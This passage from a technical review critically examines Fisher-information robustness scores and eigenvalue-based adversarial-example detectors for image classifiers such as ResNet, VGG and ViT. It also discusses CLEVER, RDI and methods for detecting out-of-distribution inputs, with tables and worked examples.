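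Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 for chest X-rays with one for CIFAR-100, and the mean Fisher norm and the mean reciprocal ranked the two networks in opposite orders. The mean norm was 5.95 for the X-ray network and 0.73 for the CIFAR-100 network, which makes the CIFAR-100 network look more robust. The mean reciprocals were 36.28 and 5.69, which makes it look less robust. One attack fooled the CIFAR-100 network more often and the other fooled the X-ray network slightly more often, so the attacks did not settle which network was more robust. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe their metrics as consistent on these two datasets.

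### Four architectures on CIFAR-10

The main comparison covers four common architectures: DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and, for this comparison, trained each network against the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW). To find a small perturbation that changes the label, CW minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a gap between logits. It does not restrict the perturbation to a fixed norm ball.

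They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of CW and with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the attack. In the table, lower values are better except for the mean reciprocal.

| Network | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
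| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 is the most robust network in every column, but the theoretical ranking by Zhang and colleagues places it below ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 and above only DenseNet-121. They base that ranking on the layer-by-layer limits on ‖J‖ mentioned earlier. They mainly compare how many factors each limit multiplies, without inserting the trained weights, so the true values need not follow the same order. Ranking the networks by measured mean Fisher norm puts four of the six pairs in the predicted order, where guessing would get three right on average. Zhang and colleagues call the theoretical trend "largely consistent" with the measurements, which overstates the agreement.

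VGG16's mean reciprocal is almost 800 times ResNet-18's, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much more robust VGG16 is. If every image had VGG16's mean Fisher norm of 0.09, the mean reciprocal would be 11. A few saturated images probably account for the rest. In a sample of 500, a single image with a Fisher norm of 2×10⁻⁸ would contribute 100,000 to the mean. Zhang and colleagues report a similar value for a ResNet-18 on MNIST, 24,510.91, and attribute it to outliers. Using the median Fisher norm would avoid this sensitivity to a few images, although rescaling the logits would still change the median.

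ViT-B/16 has a lower mean Fisher norm than ResNet-18 but does worse under both attacks. The mean reciprocal ranks these two models correctly and matches the CW ranking of all the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can replace CW "to some extent", and that the mean Fisher norm can replace CLEVER, an older score discussed below.

They set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against a different attack. But a score presented as independent of the attack should reflect vulnerability to any of them. In an earlier test in the same paper, the Fisher norm was a poor guide to vulnerability to PGD. Training a ResNet-18 against CW lowered the network's mean Fisher norm by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and lowered CW's success rate by 68%. PGD, a stronger attack, still fooled the network on 86.67% of images, only about 13% less often than before.

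### What four networks can establish

Four networks can be ranked in 24 ways, so a score unrelated to robustness has a 1 in 24 chance of matching an attack's ranking exactly. With two scores and two attacks there are four comparisons, and the probability of at least one exact match could be as high as 1 in 6. The exact match between the mean reciprocal and CW rankings is therefore weak evidence by itself.

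The success rates are also less precise than they look. Zhang and colleagues give a sample size of 500, but all eight percentages in the table fit fractions with much smaller denominators: 77 for DenseNet-121, 74 for ResNet-18, 66 for ViT-B/16 and 84 for VGG16. For example, the CW rate for ResNet-18 is 17/74. This would happen if they attacked about 100 images per network and counted only those the network had classified correctly. The differences between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-18 would then be about two standard errors under each attack, so the order of these two is not quite certain.

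On this reading, VGG16 was also the most accurate of the four on clean images and ViT-B/16 the least, so the results cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effect of how well each network learned the task. Each architecture appears only once, with one kind of training, and another training run might change the order.

An appendix contains a second set of rankings, for networks trained without attacks. These results go against the mean reciprocal:

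| Network | CIFAR-10, mean reciprocal | CIFAR-10, PGD success | MNIST, mean reciprocal | MNIST, PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 11.44 | 100% | 35.66 | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | 9.61 | 100% | 1.28 | 91% |
| DenseNet | 1.40 | 99% | 0.06 | 96% |
| VGG16 | 1.04 | 77% | 5.07 | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, VGG16 has the lowest mean reciprocal but resists PGD best. On MNIST, PGD fooled VGG16 on 1% of images and ViT-B/16 on 89%, yet ViT-B/16's mean reciprocal is seven times as high. The score would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a robust network on either dataset.

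The score also varies a good deal between measurements. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the mean reciprocal is 9.61 in this appendix and 46.46 in the main text. For the CW-trained version, it is 124.61 in one table and 186.46 in another, while the mean Fisher norm changes only from 0.77 to 0.82.

Zhang and colleagues report strong correlations across individual images. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the reciprocal Fisher norm and a robustness measure based on a local Lipschitz constant was between 0.84 and 0.90 for the four architectures. But they estimate this constant from the network's gradient at the same image, so the experiment compares two measures of local sensitivity. Correlating the reciprocal Fisher norm with the size of the smallest successful perturbation would have been more useful.

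A better test would check whether the Fisher norm predicts robust accuracy better than clean accuracy and average confidence do. It could use the networks on RobustBench, which reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack for dozens of entries. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work because calculating the Fisher norm for hundreds of large networks would take too much compute. That is true of the largest ones, but they report a time of 267, presumably in seconds, for 500 CIFAR-100 images on a ResNet-18, so a few dozen of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks should be feasible.

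### Scoring a network without its gradients

Zhang and colleagues suggest using their gradient-free estimate of the Fisher norm, described earlier, to audit commercial systems whose gradients are not available. In their tests, the estimate ranked the X-ray and CIFAR-100 versions of ResNet-18 in the same order as the full calculation, but with only two datasets the orders would match by chance half the time. The X-ray value was eight times the CIFAR-100 value in the full calculation but less than twice as large in the estimate, so an auditor would have seen little of the difference.

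The estimate was also not consistently faster. On a ResNet-18 it took 66 seconds, a quarter as long as the gradient-based calculation and slightly less than PGD. On a vision transformer it took 379 seconds, longer than both.

### CLEVER and other scores that need no attack

Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER in 2018 to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change a label. It samples points around an image and measures how steeply the gap between two logits changes at each one. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the region. The score is the gap at the image divided by this slope. For the logistic classifier with h = 5, the score is 5/5 = 1, which is the margin. Doubling the logits doubles both the gap and the slope, so the score stays at 1.

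CLEVER therefore avoids the main weakness of the Fisher norm. It is still an estimate, not a certificate, because the samples can miss the steepest point. Saturated hidden units can also make every sampled slope tiny even when the boundary is close, which makes the score much too high.

Zhang and colleagues use the name CLEVER for a simpler quantity than the original score. As they describe it, they take the largest of 100 slopes sampled within a radius of 0.1 and do not divide the logit gap by it, so a lower value is better. Ranking by this slope put the four CW-trained networks in the same order as the mean Fisher norm, and computing it took about a tenth of the time on a ResNet-18. Among the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, it put VGG16 first, in agreement with PGD, whereas the mean reciprocal had put VGG16 last. Zhang and colleagues argue that the Fisher norm provides richer information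 because it includes the network's uncertainty, but the extra information did not improve the ranking in these comparisons.

They also try to connect the Fisher norm to the certified radius of randomized smoothing, and derive an upper limit on the expected radius of

(√(2π)/4) · σ² · √(Fisher norm).

This would mean a network with a smaller Fisher norm has a smaller certified radius, which is the opposite of what their score assumes. The limit is also wrong. For the logistic classifier at h = 5 with σ = 0.5, it gives 0.064, but the certified radius is 1. The derivation goes wrong where it replaces the probability of the runner-up class with the probability of the same class at the perturbed input.

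*RDI* (2025) takes a different approach and uses no derivatives at all. It passes test images through the network, takes a feature vector for each from near the output, and groups the vectors by predicted class. Let A be the average distance from a vector to the centre of its class, and B the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score is

(B − A)/max(A, B),

which lies between −1 and 1. Tight, well-separated classes score close to 1. Multiplying all the features by ten changes nothing, so the network cannot raise this score by scaling up its outputs.

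However, the score does not measure how far the input must move to shift the features. In the earlier two-input Gaussian example, the second input predicts the class as well as the first, but on a scale ten times smaller. One network might use the first input as its feature, and another the second input multiplied by ten. Their features have the same distribution, so both networks get the same score, although an attacker can fool the second network with a perturbation only a tenth as large.

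*RDI* reports that its score correlates more closely with attack success than an older score of the same kind, across six or seven architectures on each of five image datasets. It also reports that the score takes, on average, one thirtieth of the time PGD takes to compute. However, some of the attacks in the comparison were weak. On CIFAR-10 the PGD attack had a radius of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel value by at most a quarter of the radius from its starting point. The score may not predict the success of stronger attacks.

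### Eigenvalues as an alarm

Zhao and colleagues used their scatter plot as the basis for a detector. If images near the decision boundary have large eigenvalues, and attacked images usually lie near the boundary, an unusually large eigenvalue could indicate an attack. On the MNIST test set, the largest eigenvalues of images attacked with the fast gradient method (FGM) were typically much larger than those of ordinary images, though the two distributions overlapped. They also found that the eigenvalues grew as they perturbed an image further in the spectral attack's direction.

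To build the detector, they collected ordinary images, images with random noise and attacked images. They computed the 20 largest eigenvalues of G for each image and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, to separate the attacked images from the other two kinds. Without the noisy images, the forest might learn to react to any disturbance. The choice of 20 eigenvalues is odd because with ten classes G has at most nine that are not zero, so the other eleven can contain only rounding error.

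They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. They compared their detector with one by Feinman and colleagues that combines two other signals, the density of the training data around the image's features and the network's uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, density and uncertainty |
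|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 96.11% | 82.43% | 80.18% | 76.40% |
| One-step, chosen target class | 98.47% | 95.78% | 93.68% | 94.45% |
| Optimisation-based | 95.67% | 95.35% | 99.45% | 93.77% |
| Iterative FGM | 99.10% | 98.81% | 99.43% | 98.90% |
| Spectral | 93.13% | 85.97% | 98.01% | 93.54% |

The eigenvalues do better in nine of the ten comparisons, and they seem to capture more than uncertainty does. Against iterative FGM on MNIST, uncertainty alone had an AUC of 25.46%. An AUC below 50% means that the network was generally more certain about the attacked images than about ordinary ones. The eigenvalues still separated the two groups almost perfectly, although a forest trained on such images could also learn to flag unusually small eigenvalues.

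An AUC can make a detector seem more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for attacked and ordinary images, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. A detector with an AUC of 96.11% would then catch 57% of attacks, and one with an AUC of 80.18% would catch only 13%. If one image in a thousand is an attack, even the better detector would raise about 18 false alarms for each attack it caught. Zhao and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates.

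A real detector will also face attacks that were not in its training set. Zhao and colleagues trained the forest on one attack at a time on MNIST and tested it on all five. The AUC ranged from 89.47% to 98.96%, so the eigenvalues of different attacks evidently have much in common. The detector trained on spectral attacks did worst, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these examples vary less because they lie in fewer directions. But this detector reached only 89.67% on spectral attacks, while the one trained on the targeted one-step attack reached 98.57% on them. Training on the attack used in the test should normally help, so the differences may be due more to the training samples than to geometry.

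Martin and Elster also used the Fisher information to inspect adversarial examples, in a paper from 2019.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All five attacks in these tests aim only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score low. The results therefore don't show how well the detector handles such an attacker. To support a claim of security, its designers have to attack the classifier and the detector together, with full knowledge of how both work.

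Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test. They do mention Carlini and Wagner (2017), who found that attackers could evade earlier detectors by modifying the attack's objective. They list the density and uncertainty detectors of Feinman and colleagues among those detectors, so outperforming these two does not show that the eigenvalues would be any harder to evade.

The logistic classifier gives a reason to doubt that the Fisher norm can reliably detect attacks. From a clean input at h = 5, the norm rises 38-fold on the way to the boundary, so a detector would easily flag an attack that stops just past it. If the attacker continues to h = −5, the classifier is confidently wrong and the norm is back to its starting value. This requires a perturbation of length 2 instead of 1. On brittle networks, where the smallest successful perturbation is far below what a person would notice, an attacker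 can often double it without a person noticing.

Real attacks can also raise confidence. When an attack changed a classifier's label for an image from panda to gibbon, the top probability rose from 57.7% to 99.3%, so the factor p(1 − p) for the top class fell from 0.244 to 0.007. Unless the logits became much steeper, the Fisher norm would have been lower for the attacked image than for the original.

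In a real network the steepness of the logits also varies, and an attacker may find it hard to reach a region where all nine eigenvalues look normal. The detector might therefore be harder to evade than the logistic example suggests, but finding out how much harder would require an attack designed to evade it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also use Fisher geometry to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, such as a photograph of a flower given to a network trained on X-rays. These inputs can occur without an attacker, so a detector can be useful here even if an attacker could evade it.

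*Igeood* (2022) uses the Fisher–Rao distance for this purpose and motivates it with one-dimensional normal distributions. The older Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a sample lies from the mean of the training data. The Fisher–Rao distance between two normal distributions also depends on the difference in their spread. If both have the same mean but one has four times the standard deviation of the other, the Mahalanobis distance between their means is zero, while the Fisher–Rao distance is √2 · ln 4, or about 1.96. This advantage requires an estimate of the spread of the unfamiliar data, from real or artificial examples.

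More recent work uses local sensitivity instead of distance. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, find that out-of-distribution inputs have higher Fisher–Rao sensitivity, which they measure by the trace of a Fisher matrix. They show that this trace connects two signals other detectors use: the size of the network's internal features and the uncertainty of its output.

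The Fisher matrix of the last layer's weights gives exactly such a product. If f is the feature vector that enters the last layer, the derivative of ln pₖ with respect to those weights is (eₖ − p)fᵀ. Averaging its squared length over the classes gives

trace = ‖f‖² · (1 − Σₖ pₖ²).

This Fisher matrix is taken with respect to the weights, not the input, so a high value does not mean that a small change to the image would alter the output.

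The product can be almost the same for a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, because small features can offset high uncertainty. Suppose a familiar image has a squared feature length of 100 and output probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Its trace is 100 × 0.0198, or 1.98. An unfamiliar image with a squared feature length of 4 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a trace of 4 × 0.48, or 1.92, even though the network is much less certain about it. Nguyen and colleagues also find the multiplicative form limiting and move to a score that adds separate terms. They describe the final method as competitive with existing detectors.

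*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the trace of the feature Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's features. For cross-entropy loss and a linear last layer with weights W, this Hessian is WᵀCW, where C is again diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is the Fisher matrix with the features in place of the input. The paper reports substantially larger traces for out-of-distribution data. It also proves a supporting theorem under simplified assumptions, in which the in-distribution data form a mixture of Gaussians and the out-of-distribution data are a rotated version of the in-distribution data.

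Nguyen and colleagues note that networks often remain overconfident in regions the training data did not cover, whereas the intuition behind the theorem is that they are less confident there. When a network is overconfident, C is close to zero and the trace is small, so an unfamiliar input can look as safe as a familiar one. Detectors of this kind probably work best on inputs the network is already somewhat unsure about.
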